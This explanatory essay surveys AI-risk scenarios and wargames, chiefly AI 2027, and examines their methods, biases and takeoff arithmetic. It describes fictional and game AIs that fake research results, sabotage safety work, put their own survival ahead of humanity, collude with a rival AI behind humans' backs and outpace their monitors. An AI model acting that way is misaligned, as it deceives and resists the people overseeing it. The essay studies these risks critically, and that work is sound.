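# Scenario Exercises in Which AI Misalignment Is Discovered With Only Months to Respond

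## The situation these exercises depict

Since about 2018, researchers have used written scenarios and role-playing games to explore how the arrival of very powerful AI might go. A scenario is a dated story of how events could unfold. A tabletop exercise is a game in which people play governments, companies and sometimes the AI, and a facilitator decides what follows from their choices. The best known of these works depict, wholly or in part, the same predicament. A company's best AI does most of the company's research, and there are signs that it is deceiving its makers. They could stop using it, but a close rival might then take the lead and gain a great deal of military and economic power. If they keep using it, they may permanently lose control of it. They have weeks or months to decide, on incomplete evidence.

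The best-known version is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a largely month-by-month story with two endings. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit whose director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

### Misalignment, and how training can produce it

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. It is adversarially misaligned, a narrower and worse condition, when it also knows that its goals differ and is willing to deceive its developers to pursue its own. A chatbot that flatters people because flattery scored well in training is misaligned, but its behaviour can be explained without supposing that it has a plan. A research system that falsifies results so that its developers keep trusting it is adversarially misaligned. Developers can find an ordinary fault by testing more, but if a system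 behaves well because it recognises a test, more testing of the same kind may only produce more reassuring results.

Developers train a modern AI by trial and error rather than writing its goals line by line. The system attempts a task, a grader (a person, a program or another AI) scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, described a weakness of this method in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on the blog Cold Takes. The grader can reward only what it can see. Suppose an AI tries out a new algorithm that turns out to be useless. The AI can report the failure, or fake the data and report a success. If the grader spots the fake, the penalty pushes the system towards honesty. If the grader misses it, the false report gets the higher score,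 and training makes such reports more likely. After many rounds, the system can end up honest only about work the grader can check, while its other reports are convincing whether or not they are true.

Kokotajlo and colleagues use the same mechanism in their story. One of their fictional AIs passes honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning problems, because researchers can tell true answers from false ones on those problems and train accordingly. It still tells people what they want to hear about politics or philosophy.

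Punishing the deceptions that developers detect helps less than it seems to, because the number of known incidents would fall whether the system had become honest or better at hiding. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who looked unusually clean for years while running a sophisticated doping operation. A related problem is named after King Lear, whose daughters were loving until he gave up the throne. Good behaviour while humans hold power is likewise weak evidence of how an AI system will behave once they lose it.

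None of this shows that training will produce a deceiver. An honest system and a skilled liar would earn the same scores from a grader that cannot distinguish them, so developers cannot tell from the scores alone which one they have. How often training produces the liar is a separate and disputed question. Karnofsky noted that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI ran from roughly 1% to roughly 99%, and he offered the essay more as a way to visualise possibilities than as an argument for them.

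### Fast progress without a sudden jump

These exercises mostly assume a continuous takeoff, in which AI capability rises without a sudden jump, though it may rise very fast. In one older picture of AI danger, a single system leaps overnight from below human ability to far above it. A continuous takeoff seems safer because, if every intermediate level of ability exists for a while, people can study a slightly dangerous AI before anyone builds a very dangerous one, and correct their methods as they go.

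Once AI does AI research, each improvement speeds up the work on the next. This is usually measured by the research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI doing research than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 4, a year's worth of algorithmic progress takes three months, and at 50 it takes about a week. In the fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the multiplier rises from 4 to 50 in six months. But testing a model, arguing over the results and briefing a government still take about as long as they did before. By the time people agree on what a warning sign means, the AI that produced it may already have helped to build a successor that is harder to check. The response window, meaning the calendar time between the first evidence of misalignment and the point after which people can no longer correct the AI, can therefore be short even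 if development skips no steps.

Sceptics expect physical limits to stretch the process over decades, because researchers need scarce computing power for their experiments and the wider economy needs time to build factories. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, replies that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips, and that AI can improve a long way inside a data centre before it needs anything from factories. The team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants and no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Alexander argues that these gains compound, so that reaching superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) takes about a year. That is a large conclusion to draw from modest answers to a hypothetical question, and it depends on how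 quickly the gains diminish. If it is even roughly right, there is no time to pass a new law or run a public campaign, and the outcome depends heavily on the people already inside the company.

### The story of AI 2027

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, sets out to build AIs that are good at AI research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has much less computing power and trails by about six months in mid-2026. In early 2027, Chinese agents steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. Meanwhile, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain build Agent-3, which writes code better than any human and does much of its reasoning in internal signals that people cannot read. By June, most of the company's human researchers have little to contribute. By August, the White House sees the contest with China as an arms race.

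Agent-4 arrives in September 2027 and is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it and puts it in charge of the company's cybersecurity. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks far more than honesty, and it treats its developers' rules much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. The older Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses as a monitor, detects signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. Alarmed staff write a memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*. The government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee, which must vote on whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

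The story splits at that vote. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running, Agent-5 gains the government's trust, and the American and Chinese AIs strike their own bargain, which ends in the killing of almost all humans in 2030. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain confirms the deception, shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds from a more transparent design. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project* sums up the outcome as "utopia (sort of)".

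Other exercises enter the same predicament at different points:

- The tabletop game that accompanies the scenario, which the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes, starts in the story's April 2027, just after the theft, and most runs end with superintelligence.
- In *Intelligence Rising*, players run governments such as those of the United States and China, and AI developers, as all of them try to build radically transformative AI.
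- The research organisation RAND runs a series, the Day After AGI exercises, in which players advise the American president. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on a version in which a huge cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls.
- The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, is a recommendation and not a forecast: American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

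RAND's cyberattack game begins at a later stage than the other exercises. Its players learn about the rogue AI after it has spread through the world's computer networks, when it is too late to correct it quietly inside one company. Rich Girven counts 52 runs across the nine scenarios in the RAND series.

### From free-form games to AI 2027

The early games looked much further ahead and moved more slowly. *Intelligence Rising* began in 2018 as a free-form exercise. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reviews two years of its development and over 30 events, each with between 3 and 70 people. Players took a role, such as a president or the head of a technology company, and could attempt anything they had time for. One game reached 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and newspaper reports that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly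 meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Sources in the game put their confidence in the system's safety at anywhere from 25% to 75%. A similar finding sets off the crisis in AI 2027. But each turn in these games covered one or two years, so a decision that had to be made within weeks would not have had its own turn.

In *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022), Karnofsky proposed working out strategy on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. The essays follow an imaginary company, Magma, which has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year. Its lead is the time before there is much chance of anyone else deploying something comparable, which is more than six months but less than two years. In a footnote to *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022), Karnofsky warns that the whole crisis could last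 longer than this, because Magma spends much of the story trying to stay ahead.

Karnofsky also named two opposing dangers. Action risk is the chance that Magma's own AI proves misaligned and causes a catastrophe, and inaction risk is the chance that Magma holds back and a less careful developer causes one. OpenBrain's leaders face the same dangers in harsher conditions. Magma has at least half a year, and Karnofsky assumes that it means well and can work with a competent international agency, a setup he calls "relatively rosy". OpenBrain has two months, its leaders want to keep going, and the AI under suspicion already does most of the work.

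Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 in April 2025. Because the title is easy to misread, they added a note that November clarifying that 2027 was their modal forecast for AGI, the single most likely year, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. The median is the year by which a forecaster gives AGI an even chance of having arrived, and it falls after the mode when the remaining probability is spread over many later years. A forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still expect AGI to arrive after 2029. The dates can therefore slip without changing the sequence of events much. They have also moved both earlier and later. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that AI agents' coding progress over the previous three to five months had been faster than it expected.

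Whatever the year, the outcome of such a story depends on a handful of questions:

- How long is the response window?
- Is the evidence strong enough to move people who have good reasons to want to carry on?
- Who has the authority to stop the AI, and how quickly can they use it?
- How far behind is the rival, and is the rival's AI any safer?
- Would both sides stop if each could check that the other had?
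- What does the AI do in the meantime, especially if it runs the company's security?
- If people do slow down, can they use the extra months to build an AI that they have good grounds to trust?

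## How the scenarios are written and the games are played

Researchers rely on written scenarios and games because they cannot run experiments on a crisis that has not happened. The AI Futures Project used both to make AI 2027, and each influenced the other.

### Writing AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time. They started with the months up to mid-2025, then wrote what they thought would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over.

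Sun (2025), in *Forecasts vs. Fiction*, interviewed Kokotajlo about the process, which took about five people more than half a year of full-time work. When they reached 2027, where events become much stranger, they would stop writing, play several games and take ideas from them for the next part. They considered turning the events of one game directly into the scenario, but wrote their own plot instead. The draft that became the published version dates from December 2024. More than 100 people commented on it, and the team spent the next couple of months working through the comments while Scott Alexander rewrote the prose to make it more engaging. In all, the team counts about 25 tabletop exercises behind the scenario. (Elsewhere on the same website, the AI Futures Project gives the figures as more than a dozen exercises and hundreds of reviewers.)

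The evidence behind the story is uneven. For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up its own development in the story, so the team had to estimate how much those trends would change. It had no comparable data for politics. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team asked people at Washington think tanks, congressional staff and AI policy specialists what they expected, found that nobody knew, and went with its best guess. In an early draft, California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, became law, which did not happen in reality.

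Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the research supplements published with the story make it a serious contribution to the debate. They cover computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, AI goals and security. The team worked on the supplements and the story together, revising both for months, so the plot is not the output of a model. No supplement forecasts how a committee of officials and executives would vote on Agent-4. The whole story depends on that political decision, and the team had the least evidence about politics.

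The team says it was not trying to reach any particular ending. Its first complete version led to the race ending, its best guess about what would happen. It then wrote the slowdown ending from roughly the same starting position, because it also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that this was harder and took several attempts, because they had to get from a bad situation to a good result, whereas for the race ending they only had to ask what would happen next. They attached a note to the slowdown ending saying that it makes optimistic technical assumptions and that they do not endorse many of the actions in it.

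The race ending is a forecast, while the slowdown ending shows one way in which humans might keep control, so the two are not presented as equally likely. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the race ending as the only realistic path in the scenario and the slowdown ending as "an exercise in hope". MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be very hard to control.

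### The rules of the game

The AI Futures Project starts its game in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that the team considers close to a robust prediction. The team thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before then but will consider extreme moves afterwards.

A session takes about four hours and needs 8 to 14 people. *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to start gaming out AI's future* (Goldman, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, lists the roles in one session. Some players represented the branches of the US federal government, including the president and the president's chief of staff. Others played the Chinese government and its AI companies, Taiwan, NATO, the leading Western AI company, its trailing rivals, the companies' safety teams, independent safety groups, the press, the public, and the AI systems.

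The game then runs as follows:

1. The player who has the AI rolls dice to find out what the AI values. It may share human values, or it may be misaligned in one way or another.
2. The players talk, bargain and act in character for a round of 30 minutes, which stands for a few months.
3. A facilitator from the project decides what follows from their actions. Where the result is unclear, the dice settle it.
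4. The next round begins with a more capable AI. Its abilities rise at the pace that AI 2027 forecasts.

If a round stands for three months, each minute of play represents about three days, so players who spend ten minutes arguing over a warning sign use up a month. This puts them under time pressure similar to that in the story, but the game also removes many real-world delays. A player can halt a project or offer a treaty in one sentence, without involving lawyers, translators or slow-moving agencies.

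The project has run the game more than 30 times. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Every run has included cyberattacks. China invades Taiwan in some runs, and a few have escalated to world war. Sometimes the governments hardly react and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI turns out to follow human intentions in some runs and not in others.

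Little else about the rules is public. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a post seeking a developer, proposes an online version in which language models would play the other characters, so that millions of people could eventually take part without a facilitator. One reader interested in the job asked whether anyone had written up how the game works, because the published summary contained so little about its mechanics. Without the odds on the dice or a record of the facilitators' rulings, outsiders cannot easily tell which results came from the players and which from the facilitators.

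### Playing the misaligned AI

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a 2025 session. Adler, a safety researcher, had left OpenAI that January after four years. A dozen people sat in a conference room, with the players acting as the American president and chief of staff directly across from Adler. One man on Adler's left represented the entire AI safety community.

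The dice produced an AI that was not evil, but Adler, who played it, was to put its survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two ever conflicted. An AI with those values could cooperate sincerely for several rounds. The conflict would appear only when somebody proposed to shut it down, which is also when the other players would most need to know whether they could trust it.

The AI became more capable each round, including at training even more powerful AIs. Adler told Goldman that some conversations were awkward because the other players kept asking the AI for advice about superintelligence. Then the organisers made a surprise addition of a second player, whose rogue AI was held by the Chinese government.

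Adler had expected a contest between humans and AI, but came away from the session thinking that the biggest power struggle might be between AI systems, which could compete with each other or collude. Adler therefore called how directly AIs will be able to communicate "a really important question" and said people should monitor the messages that pass between them. Adler also recommended that companies borrow methods that security staff use against insider threats. A bank limits what any one employee can do instead of relying on every employee to be honest, and a company could restrict, supervise and if necessary shut down its AIs on the same principle.

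The struggle between AIs could arise only because the organisers had put a second AI in the game, and one session cannot show that real systems would behave this way. Adler's advice is better supported than the observation that prompted it, because a company that cannot tell whether its AIs are honest has good reason to read the messages they exchange, whether the chance of collusion is 5% or 50%.

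### What writers and players discover

The best results from this kind of work are ideas that nobody in the room had thought of beforehand. Kokotajlo's favourite example comes from a game played between drafts, in which somebody suggested using very capable AIs to design a lie detector that works. Two countries that did not trust each other could then test each other's leaders every day, asking whether they knew of any treaty violations. The president also used the device to check the loyalty of officials, found that a number of them had been pretending, and set off a coup and a countercoup. The game shows that a working lie detector could very quickly make a treaty easier to enforce and a government less stable, though it does not show that such a device is possible.

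Writing a scenario can also expose a missing step in a plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the team's work on a later scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause development. Partway through, the team noticed that neither country would have a good way to check that the other had paused, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The team added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and changed its real-world policy priorities as well. A list of recommendations could have included "agree to a pause" without anybody noticing the problem.

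In September 2025, Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the AI Futures game for 19 leaders of animal advocacy groups, who met in Warsaw. The story began in January 2029. Over four rounds in three hours, the advocates tried their usual methods, such as mass campaigns and pressure on companies, and found that these needed more time than they had. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until the company's AI could do their jobs and the government ordered the company to fire them. One participant said afterwards that the animal groups had been "woefully underprepared". The game doesn't reliably predict what will happen in 2029, but the groups learned from it that they had no strategy for a situation like the one in the game.

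Games and scenarios also reveal conflicts of interest. While writing an earlier, unpublished scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo realised that a company's attitude to regulation may depend on its place in the AI race. Once one company pulls ahead, its rivals have a reason to call for transparency and safety rules, regardless of what they said when they were ahead. During a crisis, a government cannot use these calls alone to judge how dangerous the leading company's AI is.

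### Why the results are not probabilities

A game's designers decide how often the dice make the AI misaligned, and different odds would lead to a different number of takeovers. If the AI took over in 20 of 30 games, that would therefore not mean the chance of a real takeover is about two-thirds. The runs also share a starting point, a pace and often a facilitator, so 30 games provide much less than 30 independent pieces of evidence. Every run of the Sentient Futures game ended with the United States and China heading towards war, which might reflect something real about the two countries or a starting scenario that the organisers themselves called amateur.

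Every detail added to a scenario makes it less likely. If a story makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Kokotajlo accepts this and told Sun that the probability of literally this scenario happening is "extremely small". Readers may still come away more confident than they should be. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this risk and connects it to the simulation heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when it is easy to imagine. It also points out that a story has no natural way to show which parts are uncertain, since a writer can't say that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability" and then continue the plot.

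Sun summarises several critics of AI 2027. Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argue that it uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable and hides how much influence people have, and the blogger titotal argues that errors in its model created a dangerous illusion of certainty. Kokotajlo is more worried that AI companies might cite the scenario to raise money and go faster, or to excuse cutting corners on safety by saying that China or a careless rival would otherwise win. Kokotajlo defends the scenario by arguing that companies would find a justification anyway, and that the public has to think about the danger to avoid it.

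The alternative is to write several futures instead of one. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends testing each strategy against a range of plausible futures, as a complement to forecasting. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, listed 25 factors that could shape advanced AI and narrowed them to nine, such as whether AI automates AI research and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of China's. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations, then discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and sorted the rest into about ten groups.

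This makes it harder to fixate on a single story, but it does not produce probabilities. The think tank left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought futures with misuse were more useful to policymakers, not because it thought the others were unlikely. The number of its scenarios that go badly therefore partly reflects that choice.

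### Four sources of bias

The pace of AI progress is the most important assumption in the AI Futures game, and the players cannot change it. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it plausible that the events of 2027 could run up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. At a fifth of the speed, AI would take five years instead of one to go from a good research engineer to superintelligence, and each round would cover fifteen months instead of three. A government could pass laws and hold an election in that time. At five times the speed, the same progress would take about ten weeks and could fit in a single round. So when players conclude that there was no time to act, their conclusion partly reflects the pace the facilitator gave them at the start.

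In the interview with Goldman, Adler answered sceptics by saying that AI 2027 is the best available work by people who spent months on research and expert interviews, and that the world should be ready in case they are right. This is a good reason to play the fast version, but it would also be useful to play slower ones and see which decisions still go wrong when people have five times as long.

A human also has to play an AI that is supposed to be smarter than any human. Adler acknowledged that a real superintelligence would come up with better plans, so in that respect the game understates the danger of a misaligned AI. But it can also overstate the danger, because a player told to act as a rogue AI will probably look for a clever plot, while a real system might have muddled goals and no plot. The facilitator also has to judge superhuman abilities, deciding in a minute or two whether an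 attempt at persuasion or hacking succeeds, with no real case to compare it with. Language models could take over in an online version, and the project could then run thousands of games and change one assumption at a time. The results would still depend on how language models portray presidents and rogue AIs.

The players are not a random sample either. Most people who spend an afternoon simulating superintelligence think it might arrive. Adler is a friend of Kokotajlo, worked with him at OpenAI, and reviewed AI 2027 before publication. The project lists no Chinese officials among its past players, so whoever plays China may be guessing at how the Chinese government would react. Sentient Futures chose its participants for their influence on the animal movement and gave them roles that matched their expertise. It cautioned that the game was only as good as their ability to think like their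 characters.

The AI Futures Project thinks it helps to have real people play the roles. A lone writer can forget that a rival would react, or assume that a country will keep to a treaty when it would gain by cheating. Each player in a game looks after one set of interests, so somebody is likely to notice such mistakes. The team describes the resulting stories as "roughly in equilibrium", meaning that nobody passes up a move that would clearly have served them. One reader of the team's post objected that actual leaders do not behave like this, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example of policy driven by ego or whim. The objection matters most when one person has to decide quickly in a crisis.

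The scenario and the game are not independent of each other. The team used games to write AI 2027, then built a game that starts partway through AI 2027 and follows its pace. The AI Futures Project says its 2026 scenario, AI 2040, also draws on tabletop exercises. An idea can pass between games and scenarios in this way and seem better supported each time. In AI 2027's race ending, for example, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal behind the humans' backs, and Adler left the game worried that AIs might collude. These are not two separate findings. The team did write its own plot instead of copying one from a game, and it sought comments from many outsiders, including the well-known AI sceptic Gary Marcus. Both steps help, but neither tests the story against real events.

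Wargame designers in general have trouble testing whether their games are accurate. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025), who studied 43 runs of Intelligence Rising, regard games as one of the most feasible ways to anticipate AI futures, which is more a comparison with other methods than a claim about accuracy. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the organisers evaluate that game by surveying players before and after, observing play and asking facilitators for their assessments. These methods can show that players changed their minds, but finding out whether they changed them in the right direction would require a real crisis for comparison. The makers of the games mostly make more modest claims. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, for instance, presents its exercises as a way to anticipate risks and test strategies.

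An advantage of dated scenarios is that events can prove them wrong. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that took about two months of half-time work. It got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT came out, it predicted sweeping American export controls on AI chips, training runs that cost $100 million, and models that improve their answers by reasoning step by step. That record is impressive on technology and on one government policy, but none of those predictions was about how a company behaves when it suspects its own AI of deceiving it. The record therefore supports the early chapters of *AI 2027* much more than the vote in October.

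## Why the time to respond is measured in months

In the race ending of AI 2027, people have two or three months to respond. The first signs that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain appear in September 2027. In November the company starts using Agent-5, and the older AIs meant to monitor it are either too weak to follow what it does or already on its side. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that people could probably still shut Agent-5 down in December, but it makes sure they never see evidence that would persuade them to.

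The figure of months for the time to respond comes mostly from an estimate of how fast AI research will go once AIs do most of it. Some parts of this estimate are much better supported than others.

### What the research multiplier measures

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement published with the scenario, defines the research multiplier by imagining two versions of the same company. The first uses AI to help improve its algorithms, while the second cannot use any AI from after 2024 for that purpose. Neither can add much computing power. If the second company needs five weeks to make the progress the first makes in one, the multiplier is 5.

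The multiplier is therefore a ratio between the speeds of the two versions of the company. If good ideas become harder to find, both versions slow down, and the multiplier can stay at 50 while the improvement per week falls.

It also includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. A superhuman coder, as the supplement defines it, is an AI that does the coding part of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best human coder, and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that it would make coding about 100 times faster. The company would still have to run the experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Faster coding helps with this work indirectly. The company can give all its chips to the most urgent project for a while, because the team has its next experiment ready almost immediately, for a gain of 1.5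 to 3 times. It can also run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they ruin a run, and test more variables at once. However, copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which reduces the gain. Multiplying these guesses gives an overall research speedup of 5.8 times, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5.

The multiplier applies to progress in algorithms, not computing power. Historically, about half of AI progress has come from better algorithms and half from more chips, and the scenario's AIs do not make chips arrive sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore treat algorithmic progress at 4 times the normal rate as roughly doubling the overall rate of AI progress.

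The multiplier rises as follows in the story:

| Date in the story | Research multiplier | Time to make a year of ordinary algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 4 months |
| March 2027 | 4 | 3 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| August 2027 | 25 | 2 weeks |
| September 2027 | 50 | 1 week |

In September, OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think about 50 times as fast as a human. It is a coincidence that the multiplier is also 50. A workforce of that size and speed can do far more than 50 times the work of the human staff, but it has to share a limited supply of chips for its experiments, and this holds the multiplier down. (DeepCent, with even fewer chips, is at 10 in August.)

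### From years of human research to months on the calendar

To forecast how long the takeoff lasts, Kokotajlo and Lifland divide it into three steps between four kinds of AI. The first is the superhuman coder. The second, the superhuman AI researcher, does every part of AI research as well as the best human and, like the coder, works much faster and in many copies. The third, the superintelligent AI researcher, surpasses the best human researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the company's typical one, measured in doublings of research output. The fourth, superintelligence, has a similar advantage at every cognitive task.

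For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help or additional chips. They then divide each estimate by the multiplier and add up the results. The table gives their median estimates alongside the story's dates.

| Step | Time for humans alone | Multiplier at start and end | Calendar time | Step ends in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (March 2027) to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | about 4 months | August 2027 |
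| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | about 4 months | November 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | about 2 months | December 2027 |

The division takes some care because the multiplier grows during each step. In the middle row, 19 years of work would take about nine months at a constant multiplier of 25, and four weeks at a constant 250. The answer lies in between. If the multiplier grows by a constant percentage for each year's worth of progress, the calendar time T is

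T = H × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

where H is the time for humans alone, a is the multiplier at the start and b is the multiplier at the end. With H = 19, a = 25 and b = 250, T comes to 0.30 years, or a little under four months. The same formula gives 0.16 years for the last step. Both match the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. For the first step it gives 0.4 years, against their 0.3, because they also allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder turns out to be a superhuman researcher already.

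In total, the AIs do about 118 years' worth of human research. The three medians add up to about nine months, but the median forecast for the whole process is 13 months, ending in April 2028. The forecast is longer because a slow step can add years or decades, while a fast one can save only a few months. The story reaches superintelligence in December 2027, four months before the median date in the forecast that supports it.

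The human-only times are the softest part of the calculation. Nobody has built a superhuman AI researcher, let alone measured how much work lies beyond it. Kokotajlo and Lifland get the figure of 19 years by an argument about diminishing returns:

1. Suppose that by the time an AI matches the company's typical researcher, the field has put in the equivalent of 10 years of research at the 2025 rate.
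2. Suppose that reaching a superhuman AI researcher takes 5 more years. The total is then 15, or 1.5 times what it was.
3. The next step is twice as long, counted in doublings of ability. If each doubling of ability needs the same percentage increase in total research, the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice over, from 15 to about 34 years.
4. The step therefore takes about 34 − 15 = 19 years.

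Changing the second line from 5 years to 10 would double the total in that step and quadruple the total in the next, from 20 to 80, which would raise the answer from 19 years to 60. By the formula above, the calendar time would rise from under four months to about eleven. Nobody can say with much confidence whether 5 or 10 is the better guess.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's own ranges are much wider than this. They give an 80% chance that going from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher takes between two weeks and 56 years. In the story, people find out about Agent-4 during this step, so most of the response window falls inside it. Three forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a median of one year for the same step, about three times as long. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. A window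 of a few months is thus the middle of a very wide range, with most of the uncertainty on the slow side.

### What a two-week debate costs

Suppose the warning signs appear when the multiplier is 50, and people will lose the ability to correct the AI three months later. Over those 13 weeks, the AIs make as much algorithmic progress as human researchers would make in 650 weeks, or 12.5 years. If staff and officials spend two weeks arguing over whether the signs are real, the AIs make almost two years of progress. A test that researchers designed at the start of the argument could be out of date by the end.

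These figures count only algorithmic progress. When chips are included, overall progress speeds up by about half as much, so the three months amount to about six years of progress and the debate to about one. However, a constant multiplier of 50 is too low for the race ending, where the multiplier keeps rising. Between August and December 2027, OpenBrain completes the last two steps in the table, which would take humans 114 years by the median estimates.

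The debate uses up this much of the window only if the AI keeps working while people argue. OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 until it has done more tests. Research would then continue at a lower multiplier, so the two weeks would use up less of the window. The window is better measured in research than in days, and the company can choose how fast to use it up. In the race ending, it chooses to continue at almost full speed.

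Kokotajlo and colleagues also caution that, at a year of algorithmic progress per week, OpenBrain will soon reach the limits of the Agent-4 paradigm, meaning the basic design on which Agent-4 is built. The 12.5 years in the example may therefore bring less improvement than 12.5 years at the usual rate. If Agent-4's design had only two years of improvements left in it, the AIs would find them in two weeks, and progress would then stall until somebody came up with a better design. A stall would give people more time to study a system that had stopped changing. In the story they get little of that time, because Agent-4 is itself looking for the new design, which becomes Agent-5.

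The scenario's team considers speeds from five times slower to five times faster plausible, and the example changes a great deal across that range. At a multiplier of 10, the same 12.5 years of research would take 15 months, and a two-week debate would use up about 3% of the window. At 50, the debate would use up 15%. At 250, the entire window would last 18 days, and the debate would take up more than three-quarters of it. These figures don't establish how long companies and governments need to reach such a decision, but a process that takes a month would fit easily into the 15-month window and finish too late for the 18-day one.

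### If experiments set the pace

The most serious objection to the calculation is that limited computing power would slow research. AI researchers learn largely by running experiments, which need chips, and a million brilliant researchers with the same chips cannot run a million times as many experiments. If experiments take a fifth of the time in a research project and nothing can shorten them, research would go only five times faster even if everything else took no time. With the multiplier stuck at 5, the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher would take almost four years instead of four months, and the whole takeoff would take about 24 years. A government that found signs of misalignment during that step would have time to commission studies, pass laws and train new inspectors.

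Kokotajlo and colleagues, like Alexander, reply that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. They can often answer a question with a smaller experiment, stop a run once the result is clear, or see that an experiment isn't worth running.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how much research would speed up if researchers were faster, more numerous and more skilled. They asked six AI safety researchers how fast their work would go with a tenth of the computing power, and the median answer was 60% of the present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies depends more on chips, and estimated that with a thirtieth of the computing power it would be 22%. A researcher who works 30 times faster has a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought, so speeding everyone up 30 times would make progress about 7 times faster (30 × 22%).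 They then adjusted for having 30 times as many researchers, for all of them being as good as the best, and for their lack of diversity. The final estimate was that progress would be 26 times faster, with a 90% range of 8 to 139.

This is a real attempt to answer the objection, but it depends on very few people. The lowest of the six answers was 20%, which on the same kind of extrapolation would turn the 7 into about 3. Another method, based on answers from five current or former employees of AI companies in an earlier survey, gave 24, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two methods' results were so close. The results are not fully independent, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for having only top researchers, which comes from a survey of eight friends of the team who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A third method, which extended the reasoning behind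 the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside because it felt too high.

The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 depend on what the team calls research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. The eight friends thought that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress about six times as fast as one staffed by typical ones, and that choosing better experiments accounted for nearly two-thirds of that gain, measured in doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that returns fall off sharply at the top of the human range, so they expect AIs to go much further. They accept that without better taste, the shortage of chips would cause sharply diminishing returns.

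The disagreement with the sceptics is over whether AI can become much better than people at choosing experiments. If it can't, and the multiplier stays at 25 instead of rising to 250, the step in which people discover Agent-4's deception takes about nine months instead of four, and the last step takes almost four years instead of two months. That would be much safer, because people would have time to build and test better monitoring before superintelligence arrived. But they would still have less than a year for the part of the crisis that matters most in the story. That window would stretch to several years only if limits on chips held the multiplier to about 5.

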